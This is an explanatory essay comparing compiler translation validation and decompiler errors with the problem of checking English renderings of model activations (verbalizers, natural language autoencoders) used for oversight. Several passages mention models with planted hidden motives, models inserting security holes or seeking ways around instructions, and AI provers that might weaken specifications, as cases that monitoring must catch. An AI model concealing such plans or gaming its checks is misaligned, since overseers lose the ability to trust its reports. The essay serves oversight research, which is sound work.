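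This problem occurs in real languages such as Solidity, the main language for smart contracts, which are programs that control money on the Ethereum blockchain. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, 2026) points out that Solidity arithmetic wrapped silently on overflow before version 0.8, but since that version an overflow cancels the operation. The same text can therefore describe two different programs, and nobody can judge a translation of it without knowing the version.

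### Alive2 and the LLVM compiler

LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of code, too many to prove correct. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) instead describes a tool that compares a function before and after LLVM optimizes it. Alive2 turns both versions into logical formulas and uses Z3, a general-purpose solver, to check whether any input breaks refinement. In the 8-bit example with undefined overflow, Z3 would search for an x with 2x ≤ 255 and (2x) / 2 ≠ x. No such x exists, so the replacement is correct.

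Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite, which LLVM almost always passes, and reported 47 new bugs. The suite had missed them because its tests check so little. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr give the example of a test for an optimization that replaces division with a bit shift. Such a test might only check that the output contains a shift instruction, not that the program still computes the right number.

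One of the bugs involved the sum of four signed 8-bit numbers, which range from −128 to 127. The source computed a + b + c + d from left to right and marked each addition as never overflowing. LLVM regrouped the sum as (a + c) + (b + d) but left the additions marked that way. If a and c are 100 and b and d are −100, the running totals from left to right are 0, 100 and 0, which all fit. But a + c is 200, which doesn't fit, so the new version returns poison where the old one returned 0.

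Other disagreements could not be settled until the developers agreed on what the language meant. The English document that defines LLVM's intermediate language was vague about what happens when "select", an instruction that picks one of two values, receives poison. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible meanings and found that different parts of LLVM relied on different ones. Each part could be correct under its own reading while the compiler as a whole produced wrong programs. The project led to eight corrections to the language definition.

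Alive2 also misses bugs. It checks only a limited number of rounds of each loop, so it can't find an error that appears later. Lopes and colleagues tried it on 36 randomly chosen known bugs, and it found 29. Five of the seven misses came from a simplifying assumption about memory. Another involved an infinite loop, and the last appeared only after about 65,000 rounds of a loop.

Alive2 cannot check many real functions. When LLVM compiled the database program SQLite, it produced about 12,200 pairs of earlier and changed functions for Alive2 to compare. Alive2 confirmed 2,314 of the changes, found 38 violations, and ran out of time or memory on 2,202. Another 7,543 used features it did not support. Its results also depend on the solver Z3. Lopes and colleagues found six soundness bugs in Z3, and such bugs can make a solver give a wrong answer.

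### Why no checker can settle every case

Better engineering would reduce the number of unresolved cases but can't eliminate them for general-purpose languages. Program equivalence is undecidable for such languages (Ruffy, Wang and Sivaraman, 2020, *Gauntlet*), meaning no algorithm can correctly answer "equivalent" or "not equivalent" for every pair of programs.

An algorithm that could always decide whether two programs are equivalent would also solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program P, whether P ever stops. For any P, we can write two programs that each receive a whole number n. One always returns 0. The other runs P for n steps, then returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. These two programs are equivalent exactly when P never stops, so deciding whether they are equivalent would also decide whether P stops. It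 is easy to test whether they agree for a single n, but no algorithm can always determine whether they agree for every n.

Restricting the language can make program equivalence decidable. In P4, a language for network equipment, all data are finite and programs can't loop without limit, so equivalence is decidable. Ruffy and colleagues built a tool that found 34 bugs that made P4 compilers produce wrong programs.

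A decidable question can still take too long to answer. For unsigned whole numbers, dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y never gives more than x. Liao and colleagues used Alive2 to check this for 32-bit numbers, but it had produced no answer after two hours.

Every practical tool therefore has cases it can't resolve, and its designers have to decide how to handle them. Leroy's validators reject these cases, which makes them sound checkers: they never accept a wrong translation but may reject correct ones. Alive2 aims for no false alarms, so it raises an alarm only when it has found a violation. It misses errors beyond its loop limit, and its message of approval is "Transformation seems to be correct!" A tool might make this choice because, as Ruffy and colleagues explain, developers stop tolerating a checker that raises too many false alarms.

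A false rejection does little harm in an optimizing compiler, because the compiler can keep the unoptimized program, which is slower but correct. But if a checker rejects a correct translation of an internal message, the overseer has no such fallback and is left with a list of numbers.

### Letting an AI write the proof

A sound checker's verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the translation or the proof, so an untrusted AI model can write both. Liao and colleagues built Trivet, a tool of this kind for LLVM. A language model tries to prove that a transformation is correct and, in parallel, looks for a counterexample. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each proof step, determines whether either attempt has succeeded.

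Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 transformations. It proved all 74 correct ones and refuted 73 of the 74 wrong ones. For programs without loops, a proof took 684 seconds on average and a refutation 61 seconds. The 32-bit rule that Alive2 had failed on took 339 seconds. Unlike Alive2, Trivet can also prove that a transformation is correct for numbers of any length. But Trivet handles only whole-number arithmetic and a narrow class of loops.

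An AI model might also produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Trivet therefore rejects any proof that comes with changes to the two programs or to the theorem, or that contains placeholders for missing steps. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a similar precaution for a language in which an AI model supplies the proofs. The tool regenerates the formal specification before each check, so the model can't weaken what it has to prove. It also searches the solution for commands that would let the model assume a statement without proving it.

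Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou applied this approach to a task closer to the translation of internal messages. For each of 35 real smart contracts, AI agents proved that the machine code refines a readable specification, which an auditor can study instead. The agents also completed the specifications, starting from automatic drafts. A mistake in a specification could make the proof fail but could not lead to a false statement about the machine code. The proofs for the nine contracts measured in detail took six to 35 hours each. Readers still have to trust the formal model of the Ethereum machine, the Lean software and the definition of refinement, which leaves out transaction fees and event logs. Ordinary decompilers also turn machine code into readable code, but usually without such a proof.

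Much AI translation of code has weaker checks. The system in *More with Less* (2026) accepts a translated scientific program if it finishes without an error code and doesn't print a failure message. A program can do both and still compute the wrong numbers, so this check overstates the success rate. The paper adds a language model that audits the accepted programs, which measures success more strictly but doesn't guarantee that they are correct. *ForTress* (2026), on Fortran-to-Python translation, combines tests with formal reasoning about whether a translation rule holds beyond the tested cases.

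### The commuting square

Kirsch (2026), in *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers*, studies chains of translations between many languages. AI agents wrote all the translators, and no human reviewed the code for correctness. For each translation, Kirsch compares two ways of finding out what a program p does. One is to run p directly. The other is to translate p, run the translation and convert the result back into the terms of the original language. The translation is faithful for p if

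π(I_A(p)) = π(Λ(I_B(T(p)))).

Here T is the translator, I_A and I_B are interpreters that run programs in the source and target languages, and Λ converts the result back. π keeps only what the translation is meant to preserve, such as the contents of certain variables. The two routes form the sides of a square, and the square commutes when both routes give the same result.

The comparison also locates errors. In one test, a program jumped to an address with no instruction. The original stopped there, but the translation kept running, and the check identified the exact step and variable where they differed. Three separately written translators had the same fault, so agreement between translations doesn't prove they are correct. Kirsch suggests that translators written by AI agents may well share the weaknesses of the underlying models.

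A chain of translations can be no more reliable than its weakest step. If one step has been proved correct for all programs and the next has been checked on only one program, the chain is reliable only for that program. Two faithful steps can also combine into an unfaithful chain. Suppose one step uses a program's colour variables to recover its sizes, and the next is guaranteed to preserve shapes but not colours. Both steps meet their guarantees, yet the recovered sizes may be wrong. The same could happen when one model renders a message and another summarizes the rendering.

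### "There is a case" and "there is no case"

Kirsch also proves that positive and negative answers need different kinds of evidence. Suppose someone asks whether the 8-bit program (x × 2) / 2, with wrapping, can ever return 72. A solver works on a translated version of the program and reports that it can, with x = 200. Running the original program on 200 returns 72, which confirms the answer even if the translators and the solver have bugs, because the check relies only on that run. An example that settles a question in this way is called a witness.

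Now suppose the question is whether the program can ever return 200. It can't, because half of a number below 256 is at most 127, but no single run shows this. With 8 bits, someone could try all 256 inputs, but a program with two 64-bit inputs has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations, too many to try. A negative answer therefore needs either a proof or trust in the solver and in every translation along the way.

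The same asymmetry affects oversight. One example can prove that a model can be led to insert a security hole, but not that the model has no hidden plan.

### What could play each part when the target is English?

A checker for renderings would need a counterpart to each ingredient, starting with a meaning for the source. In one sense, an activation has an exact meaning. The remaining layers of the model are a program that takes the activation as input, so anyone with the model can run them and see the output. This corresponds to Kirsch's source interpreter. However, the output is a list of probabilities for the next word, not a statement such as "the model suspects a test". Researchers also can't agree on a meaning for an activation and write it down, as the LLVM developers could for "select". The meaning depends on how training has set up the later layers, so researchers have to discover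 it by experiment.

English sentences about activations have no official definition of truth either. Even in mathematics, where statements are unusually precise, a proof checker cannot verify the step between English and a formal language. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that translates economic theory into Lean, explains that Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms but not that it is the theorem intended in the original paper. Errors are most common at this step, so language models and people compare the statements outside Lean. To make the comparison easier, the project collects the statements in one short file, separate from proofs that can run to over a hundred thousand lines.

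Renderings could use this idea too. A short list of narrow claims, such as "Paris and London have equal scores after layer 1", would be easier to check than free text if each claim were tied to a test on the model. The list would have to leave out anything nobody has a test for. A message format whose designers fix its meaning in advance would avoid this difficulty, but it does not help with messages that models already use.

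The common framework could take several forms. A checker could convert the text into an activation and compare the two vectors, give the text to the receiving model and compare its behaviour, or reduce both text and activation to answers to a list of yes-or-no questions. Natural language autoencoders use the vector comparison, where the reconstructor plays the role of Kirsch's Λ. But Kirsch's square also includes an interpreter for the target language, which fixes what the translation means before Λ converts anything back. A natural language autoencoder has no such interpreter, so the text goes straight to a reconstructor trained with the verbalizer. No rule like Pnueli and colleagues' prevents the pair from reading 7 as 2.

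The compiler's definition of correctness has to be reversed for renderings. A compiler's output may be more definite than its source, so poison can become 200. Under the same rule, a rendering could confabulate. If a message leaves open whether the user is a tester, the text "the user is a tester" makes a claim that the message doesn't support. The message therefore has to refine the text, which means that the text must allow every possibility the message leaves open. In Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou's proofs, the machine code likewise refines the readable specification.

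With this direction, if a correct rendering rules out sabotage, then so does the message, while a rendering's silence about sabotage still proves nothing.

The proof method is harder to replace. Pnueli and colleagues could line up two programs at matching points, but an English sentence has no steps to line up with those of a network. The check is still decidable, because a model with a limited input length and numbers of fixed precision is a finite machine, so in principle someone could check every input, as with P4. But a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, like that of Qwen2.5-7B, allows roughly 10⁵¹⁸ inputs of 100 tokens, which is too many to check. Trivet succeeded where Alive2 timed out because Trivet's language model could use the algebra of whole numbers to avoid a brute-force search, but researchers have no comparable theory of how large language models work internally.

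Automation is the easiest requirement to meet. Verbalizers already run without human help, and language models can propose many claims, tests and counterexamples.

Leroy's theorem does not apply if the proof checker is a second language model that judges the renderings, because such a model is neither simple nor provably sound. A verbalizer and a judge built on similar models may also make the same mistakes.

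Rerunning the model under study is a better substitute, because the result does not depend on who proposed the test. Suppose that, according to a rendering, the model inserts a security hole whenever the prompt names a certain company. Anyone with the model can put the name in a prompt and inspect the code. If the hole is missing, the claim is false. If the hole is there, the model can insert one, but it may not do so every time. Reruns can also refute a claim that no prompt will make the model insert a hole, but they cannot confirm it, because a prompt that nobody has tried might still do so.

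## How do decompilers produce readable code that is wrong?

A decompiler takes machine instructions and writes a readable program that is supposed to do the same thing. Security analysts use decompilers on malware and on commercial software whose source code they don't have. Decompilers are more like verbalizers than compilers are, because a decompiler's input is unreadable, its output is meant for people, and those people usually have no original to compare it with. Decompilation is also old enough to have a record of its errors. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) traces the field back to a decompiler from the 1960s and says that neural decompilers, which learn to translate from examples, arrived in 2018.

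### What compilation discards

A processor doesn't need comments, variable names or types (what kind of data a variable holds), so compilers discard most of them. They also rearrange programs to make them faster. Different source programs can therefore produce the same machine code, and nothing in that code shows which of them the programmer wrote. Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues*, give an example that contains this line:

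`encoder->end = buffer + size;`

Hex-Rays, a popular commercial decompiler, turns it into

`*((_QWORD *) (a1 + 8)) = a3 + a2;`

Both lines add two numbers and store the sum 8 bytes after the start of a data structure. The decompiled line is correct but hard to read, because the names are gone and only the field's position is left. Elsewhere the output is wrong, because the decompiled function returns its first argument when the original returns nothing.

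Dramko and colleagues compared decompiled functions from open-source projects with the originals and labelled the differences. Their list has 15 main categories and 52 labels in all. It covers correctness issues, where the decompiled code does something else, and readability issues, where it does the same thing in a form that is hard to follow. These are some of the main categories:

| Category | Example | Kind of issue |
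|---|---|---|
| Incorrect name | `len` becomes `v1` | readability |
| Unusual memory access | `current->next` becomes `*((_QWORD *)(v5 + 8))` | readability |
| Unusual literal | a closing brace and a line break become 2685 | readability |
| Obscured control flow | the body of a standard function appears instead of a call to it | readability |
| Nonequivalent expression | a function call gets an extra argument | correctness |
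| Incorrect return behaviour | a function returns a value when the original returns none | correctness |

The number 2685 comes from reading the character codes of the brace (125) and the line break (10) as a single number, 125 + 10 × 256.

The taxonomy describes the decompilers of its time, which followed fixed rules and so repeated the same mistakes. Dramko and colleagues quote a reverse engineer who said that Hex-Rays is "only wrong in specific ways". An experienced reader can learn those ways and be suspicious of, say, an unexplained return value. Fixed rules can't recover a variable's name, though, because changing the name in the source leaves the machine code unchanged. A decompiler can only guess the name from what programmers tend to write in similar code.

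### Errors in rule-based decompilers

Rule-based decompilers also make mistakes that are hard to see. *D-Helix* (Zou, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested two free ones, Ghidra and angr. Like Alive2, its tool uses a solver to look for differences in behaviour, in this case between the machine code and the recompiled output. The tool could fully analyse about 52,500 of about 93,000 decompiled functions, and it reported 4,515 of them as wrong. Ghidra produced 443 of these, or 1.2% of its analysed functions. Nearly all the others came from angr, whose rate was about 26%. In a sample of 500 of angr's wrong functions, 30% were empty, which any reader would notice.

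One of Ghidra's errors was much less obvious. The original program read a character and checked whether it was less than 128. In the decompiled version, the check was whether it was less than −128. Zou and colleagues traced the error through four steps:

1. Ghidra started from the opposite condition, 128 ≤ x.
2. One rule rewrote this as 127 < x, which means the same for whole numbers.
3. Another rule shortened the constant from 32 bits to 8, which is harmless for 127 but loses the information about its sign.
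4. A pass meant to improve readability swapped the two branches of the program and turned the condition back into x < 128. A signed 8-bit number can't be 128, and the same bits stand for −128.

A signed 8-bit character is always less than 128 and never less than −128, so the original program always takes this branch and the decompiled program never does. Turning off either of the two rules removed the error. *Bin2Wrong* (2025), a tool that generates test programs for decompilers, found 48 new bugs of this kind.

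### Rewriting with language models

Language models can supply the missing names and structure. Some, called refinement models, rewrite the output of Ghidra or Hex-Rays as ordinary-looking C code. Others, called end-to-end models, translate directly from machine instructions. In *DecompileBench*, Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds with conventional decompilers on 23,400 functions from real programs. A language model acting as judge rated the language models' code easier to understand than the commercial tools' code, but the language models' code had 52.2% lower functional correctness. In *SoK*, a review of such systems, Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can write syntactically flawless code that subtly changes what the program does.

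Developers usually check a model's output by compiling it and running the tests that come with a benchmark. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, investigated what these checks miss. For each function, their system generates a small program that feeds inputs to the original. A fuzzer then builds a set of test inputs by repeatedly altering them to reach new parts of the code. The system runs the decompiled function on the same inputs and compares return values, data written to memory, global variables, crashes and hangs. Because the original function's behavior is the reference, no one has to write the expected results by hand.

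A decompiled function counts as matching only if it agrees with the original on every test input. On the established benchmarks, these inputs executed 94% to 99% of the lines in an average function. Because they are a sample of all possible inputs, the true share of equivalent functions may be lower than the measured share, but not higher.

Liu and colleagues tested eight systems in nine configurations, along with the unrefined output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays. Of the 12,133 decompiled functions that passed every test in their benchmark, about 600 (4.9%) behaved differently from the original on new inputs. Most of these failures (77%) changed an output without causing a crash. The failure rate was highest for Nova, an end-to-end model, at 13% on one benchmark.

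### Working through decode6

One of the functions in the study, decode6, converts a cell's number into its position in a grid. The numbering divides the grid into vertical bands, each six columns wide except the last, and covers one band at a time. In a grid with 16 columns and 8 rows, the two full bands hold 48 cells each, and the last band is 4 columns wide. Cell 100 is therefore cell 4 of the last band, counting from 0.

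The original uses the constant 6 to count full bands and a separate variable, D, for the width of the current band. SK2Decompile, a refinement model, merged the two into one variable, r. The merge has no effect until the last band, where r changes from 6 to 4 and the code also uses 4 for the earlier bands. In the table, "mod" is the remainder after division, and division drops the remainder.

| Step for cell 100 | Original | SK2Decompile |
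|---|---|---|
| Which band? | 100 / (8 × 6) = 2 | 100 / (8 × 6) = 2 |
| Width of this band | D = 16 − 2 × 6 = 4 | r = 16 − 2 × 6 = 4 |
| Cell number within the band | 100 − 2 × 8 × 6 = 4 | 100 − 2 × 8 × 4 = 36 |
| Column x | 2 × 6 + (4 mod 4) = 12 | 2 × 4 + (36 mod 4) = 8 |
| Row y | 8 − 1 − 4 / 4 = 6 | 8 − 1 − 36 / 4 = −2 |

The original returns (12, 6), but the readable version returns (8, −2), which is outside the grid. SK2Decompile's version passed all ten of the benchmark's tests for decode6 because none of them reaches the last band. It matched the original on only 70 of the 100 inputs that Liu and colleagues generated.

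LLM4Decompile, another refinement model, made a different mistake in the same function. The original finds the band by division and compares it with the number of full bands. LLM4Decompile's version instead checks whether the cell number is at least (full bands) × height × 6. The two tests are mathematically equivalent, but the multiplication can overflow. For cell 0 in a grid 10¹⁰ wide and 10⁹ high, the product is about 10¹⁹, which is too large for a signed 64-bit integer and wraps around to a negative number. The program therefore places cell 0 in the last band and returns a row of about −2 × 10¹⁸. This version also passed all ten tests, but it matched the original on 66 of the 100 inputs. The unrefined output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays matched on all 100.

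Neither model's training rewarded correct behaviour. LLM4Decompile learned to predict the original source text token by token. SK2Decompile's training included a reward for an intermediate version of the code, in which placeholders stand for the names:

reward = 0 if the code does not compile, and 1 + |G ∩ I| / |G ∪ I| if it does.

G is the set of placeholders in the generated code and I is the set in the reference, so the fraction measures how much they overlap. A later stage rewarded names similar to the original ones. A version of decode6 that gives wrong results in the last band can score well on all of these measures.

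### More code compiles, less of it is right

Benchmark functions are mostly short and simple, so Liu and colleagues also used 291 library functions from GitHub that came without tests. The table gives the share of functions that compiled and the share that matched the original on every input.

| System | Compiles | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% |
| LLM4Decompile, refining Ghidra | 90% | 62% |
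| DeGPT-Qwen, refining Ghidra | 74% | 69% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2, refining Hex-Rays | 80% | 71% |
| SK2Decompile, refining Hex-Rays | 41% | 32% |

LLM4Decompile improved the compilation rate more than any other refinement model. Its output matched the original for 42 functions where Ghidra's did not, but failed to match for 77 where Ghidra's did. Successful compilation was also a weaker sign of correctness for LLM4Decompile. When Ghidra's output compiled, it matched the original about 99% of the time, compared with only 69% for LLM4Decompile.

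Another 287 functions contained publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, each with an input known to crash the original. LLM4Decompile produced code that compiled for 183 of them, and 25 of these no longer crashed on that input (8.7% of all the functions and 14% of those that compiled). When GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model, worked directly from machine instructions, 11 of its 66 compiled functions no longer crashed. Ghidra's own output still crashed in every case tested, although only 30% of it compiled and could be tested.

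Liu and colleagues attribute the missing crashes to details that the models introduced, such as a different constant, a variable of a different size or an additional check. Suppose a function copies a message into a 64-byte space without checking its length. A model trained on a lot of well-written code might add the check, and an analyst reading the rewritten function would then conclude that the program did not have this vulnerability.

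### From visible gaps to inventions

A conventional decompiler's output is hard to read partly because it shows what the decompiler could not work out. In Ghidra's output, `undefined4` means four bytes of unknown type, and a name beginning with `DAT_` stands for data at a certain address. In Hex-Rays, `*(_DWORD *)(a1+40)` is the four-byte value 40 bytes past the address in `a1`. A language model might rewrite this as `session->timeout`, which is much easier to read, but neither name is in the machine code.

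LLM4Decompile removed 98% of these placeholders, while DeGPT-Qwen, which makes small edits to the existing text, removed 16%. When Ghidra's code failed to compile, 43% of the failures involved a leftover placeholder. For the models trained specifically for decompilation, between 42% and 72% of compilation failures involved a name that was in neither the original source nor the model's input.

Invented code is more worrying when it compiles. Liu and colleagues looked for fields, types and function calls that a model had invented. On the GitHub functions, 53% of the compiled outputs with an invention diverged from the original, compared with 20% of those without one. The gap remained among functions of similar length, but the inventions may not have caused the errors, since difficult functions may lead to both.

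"Invention" is also a broad term here, since only 12% of the introduced names in a sample that Liu and colleagues inspected by hand stood for something that did not exist. The others were new names for real things. Most often, a model had replaced a project's own function or macro with a familiar one from the standard library. Such a replacement looks natural but is harmless only if the project's version does nothing unusual.

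### Names from memory

A model can get a plausible name from the code it is given or from similar code in its training data. Benchmarks often consist of textbook functions, and some are known to have leaked into training data. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) describes a model that recovered the name `n` for the argument of a Fibonacci function. The name was right, but almost any textbook uses it, so the model could have produced it from memory.

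Asjad tested how much the names depend on the input by having a model refine Ghidra's output twice, once intact and once scrambled. Scrambling replaced each occurrence of a name with a random name from the same function. A loop might then initialize one variable, test another and increase a third, so nobody could follow a value from one line to the next. Asjad ran the test on 25 textbook functions and 20 new ones that no model could have memorized, because they were unpublished at the time.

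On the new functions, the names generated from intact input scored 0.072 above chance on similarity to the true names. Scrambling the input changed that score by only 0.001. A model from another company showed the same pattern. Readability scores also stayed close to the maximum, so a reader would have had no hint that the input was damaged.

The models can't have recalled these 20 functions word for word, but they may have relied on general expectations about what such code is for. They could also have worked out the names from the arithmetic, the constants and the shape of the loops, which the scrambling left intact. For example, a loop that runs until it reaches a zero byte is probably processing text. Asjad accepts that this second explanation is possible and adds that the experiment could have missed effects smaller than 0.056, which is not much less than the 0.072 by which the names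 beat chance.

### Aligning instructions instead of giving a score

A single similarity score can hide a serious error. Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2025), in *Fast, Fine-Grained Equivalence Checking for Neural Decompilers*, give the example of a function that goes through a list, rates each item and returns the highest rating. The original has one variable for the current rating and another for the best so far. A model merged them, as SK2Decompile did with the widths in decode6, and wrote code equivalent to this:

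`match = rating of this item; if (match > match) match = match;`

The second statement never does anything, because no number is greater than itself, so the function returns the rating of the last item. For ratings of 2, 5 and 3, the original returns 5 and the model's version returns 3. Two common similarity measures gave the wrong version 0.595 and 0.905, but these scores aren't proportions of anything and don't show where the problem is.

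CODEALIGN, the tool that Dramko and colleagues built, instead lists which instructions in the two functions are equivalent. It starts by pairing arguments in the same position and identical constants. It then pairs two instructions if they perform the same operation, their inputs are already paired, and they run under the same conditions:

all inputs and conditions of a and b match, and operation(a) = operation(b) ⟹ a = b.

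CODEALIGN continues pairing instructions through the program in this way. For loops, the tool assumes that the two functions agree up to some iteration and tries to prove that they agree on the next. If the proof fails, it withdraws every pair that depended on the assumption. In the list example, it pairs the instructions that step through the list and manage memory, but not the comparison or the assignment after it, so a reader can see which part is wrong and how much of the rest is right.

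CODEALIGN is sound except with respect to types, which it ignores, and the order of effects. If one program prints "A" and then "B" and the other prints them in reverse, CODEALIGN pairs both print instructions even though the programs' outputs differ. It can also miss equivalent instructions. For example, it would not pair x + x with 2 × x because the operations differ.

The tool can also fail on unfamiliar input. Asjad found that it did not work on the functions in the scrambling study. And it requires the original source code, which researchers evaluating a decompiler have but an analyst examining malware does not.

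### Readable functions that come with a proof

Some decompilers prove that their output matches the machine code. *Decompilation into Logic* (Myreen, Gordon and Slind, 2012) presents an improved version of one. It uses a formal model of what each processor instruction does to memory and to the registers (the processor's small internal stores). The decompiler derives a theorem about each instruction and joins these theorems along the paths that the program can take. It outputs a function in mathematical notation and a proof that the function describes the machine code.

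Their example is a program of four instructions that adds up a list of numbers. Slightly simplified, the extracted function does the following, where r0 to r3 are registers and m is the memory:

- record whether r2 + r3 is a valid address;
- set r1 to m(r2 + r3), the number stored at that address;
- add r1 to r0;
- subtract 4 from r3;
- stop if r3 is 0, and otherwise repeat.

Suppose r0 starts at 0, r2 is 100 and r3 is 8, with 5 stored at address 108 and 7 at address 104. The first round sets r0 to 5 and r3 to 4. The second sets r0 to 12 and r3 to 0, and the function stops.

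The accompanying certificate theorem has this form:

if sum(c, r0, r1, r2, r3, m) = (true, r0′, r1′, r2′, r3′, m′), then running the four instructions from the state (r0, r1, r2, r3, m) leads to the state (r0′, r1′, r2′, r3′, m′).

The variable c collects the side conditions, such as the addresses being valid. The theorem covers every input for which these conditions hold. It also lets a reader prove further facts about the machine code by proving them about the function.

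This decompiler also marks the places where it can't tell what a program will do. If a program jumps to an address it has just read from memory, the decompiler may be unable to tell what code will run there, so Myreen and colleagues leave a gap in the extracted function. One part of the function describes everything up to the jump, and another describes what happens if the program returns from it, but neither assumes that it does. A language model might fill the same gap with a call to an invented function.

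The guarantee doesn't cover names. The certificate would be just as valid if Myreen and colleagues had called the function `check_password`. To establish that the function adds up a list, someone has to define how the list is stored in memory and prove that the function returns its sum. The function still uses register names, so only people used to that notation can read it.

*Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) applied the method to seL4, the core of an operating system. Earlier work had proved that seL4's 9,500 lines of C meet their specification, but a compiler error could still have made the machine code wrong. The decompiler extracted functions from the 11,736 machine instructions and proved each extraction correct. Automatic solvers then helped show that these functions refine the C program.

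The proof covers every function in the earlier verification, compiled with modest optimization. It leaves out assembly routines and some of the code that controls hardware directly, and it assumes the processor model is accurate. Sewell and colleagues already had the C source code, and they used the decompiler to get a form of the machine code they could compare with it, not to make the program easier to read. The decompiler added nothing they had to take on trust.

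The software verification company Galois (2021) describes a checker that compares each output of its decompiler with the machine code, one block of instructions at a time. This is feasible because the output's structure is similar to the machine code's. A refinement model makes code readable largely by changing that structure, which makes the comparison harder.

### Counterparts in renderings

Verbalizers could fail in similar ways, although none of these studies tested them. The comparison has a basic weakness, though, because nobody can run an English description of an activation to check it against the original, as they can with a decompiled function.

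An invented field name resembles a confabulated detail, such as the white jacket in Anthropic's example. The wrong field name may do less harm, because names don't affect how code runs. A function still works if its timeout field is called `colour`, whereas a rendering consists only of words. Renderings also have no equivalent of `undefined4` to mark what is unknown. If a verbalizer can't identify which animal an activation concerns, it may write "dog", and the reader won't know that this was a guess.

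The errors in decode6 suggest that a verbalizer could describe an unusual activation as the common one it most resembles. For example, it might describe a model as debugging when the model is looking for a way around its instructions. The verbalizer would still do well on ordinary conversations, just as the decompiled code did on the ten shipped tests. But a fuzzer can reach the last band by changing the numbers it gives to a single function. A rendering describes just one activation, so a tester would have to find prompts that put the model into unusual states without knowing what those states are.

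Decompiled code can lose a vulnerability that was in the original program, much as a translation of a machine-internal message can correctly say that the message is about a login page but omit the planned security hole. But a decompiler can also remove the vulnerability by adding something, such as a length check, which makes the resulting program wrong. Liu and colleagues could measure the loss because they had an input that crashed each original program. For machine-internal messages, the nearest equivalent is a model in which researchers have planted a hidden motive, and it is uncertain how much a planted motive resembles one that arises in ordinary training.

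A verbalizer may also add information it learned in training, as the refinement models perhaps did when they named variables in scrambled code. For decompilers, some guessing is unavoidable because the machine code contains no names, and a good guess often helps the reader. But a verbalizer's rendering should describe what the activation contains, so a guess is misleading even when it is true.

Researchers could adapt Asjad's experiment to test for such guesses. They would remove one piece of information from an activation and check whether the rendering still mentions it. If it does, the verbalizer may have guessed, or the removal may have been incomplete. If the detail disappears, the result is also ambiguous, since the text may have changed only because the altered activation was unlike anything in the verbalizer's training.

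## How does the round-trip check work, and what does it measure?

A second model can translate a rendering back into a list of numbers, which is easy to compare with the original. This provides a way to test renderings, which can't be run like decompiled functions. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) depend on this comparison both to check their renderings and as their training goal, so a high score partly just means that the training worked.

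### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues choose one layer of the model they want to study, about two-thirds of the way through in most of their Claude experiments. They save one token's activation h at that layer and rescale it to length 1. As with the activation oracles, this discards the original length, so the round trip tests only the activation's direction.

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the studied model. The researchers prompt it as "a meticulous AI researcher" to write a few snippets of text that describe a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. They replace the placeholder's starting list of numbers with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a rendering by drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so two runs on the same activation give different renderings.

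The constant matters because a model's first layer doesn't normally receive activations from later layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the inserted vector much larger in magnitude than an ordinary input vector. They suspect that a large vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it, but they have not studied this carefully.

The reconstructor is another copy of the studied model, cut off after the chosen layer. It reads the rendering inside a short prompt that presents it as a text to summarize. The activation of the prompt's last token is multiplied by a learned matrix and added to a learned vector to give the rebuilt activation ĥ. The reconstructor receives neither the original activation nor the transcript, so anything it gets right must come from the rendering or from its training.

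### Calculating the score

The training loss is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations:

L = E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² ].

This number is hard to interpret alone, because the activations of some models all lie close together and are easy to guess. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) therefore compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

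FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ].

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. In the invented example below, each activation is a list of two numbers.

| Text the model is reading | h | Rendering | ĥ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | (1, 0) | "a recipe" | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.10 |
| Soup recipe | (0.8, 0.6) | "a recipe" | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.10 |
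| Trademark ruling | (−1, 0) | "a legal text" | (−0.9, −0.3) | 0.10 |
| Copyright ruling | (−0.8, −0.6) | "a legal text" | (−0.9, −0.3) | 0.10 |

The average activation is (0, 0), and its squared distance from each of the four activations is 1. The FVE is therefore 1 − 0.10/1 = 0.90, although no rendering distinguishes bread from soup. Given only "a recipe", the reconstructor does best by returning the midpoint of the two recipes.

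The score does penalize a wrong topic. If the verbalizer called the copyright ruling "a recipe", the error for that text would be 3.70 and the FVE would drop to 0. But in a larger sample with one such mistake per hundred texts, the FVE would still be about 0.86. The FVE describes the sample as a whole, so a reader checking one rendering has to look at that rendering's own error.

Even then, wrong details can go undetected. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a soup recipe" for every recipe. The reconstructor would learn to return the same midpoint for "soup", and the FVE would again be 0.90. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that "nothing in this objective constrains" a rendering to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation. Denamganaï adds that developers validate the released NLAs with the same quantity they used to train them.

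### Training the two models

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. Each rendering is paired with its target, the original activation, and each training step adjusts the reconstructor slightly to bring its output closer to that target.

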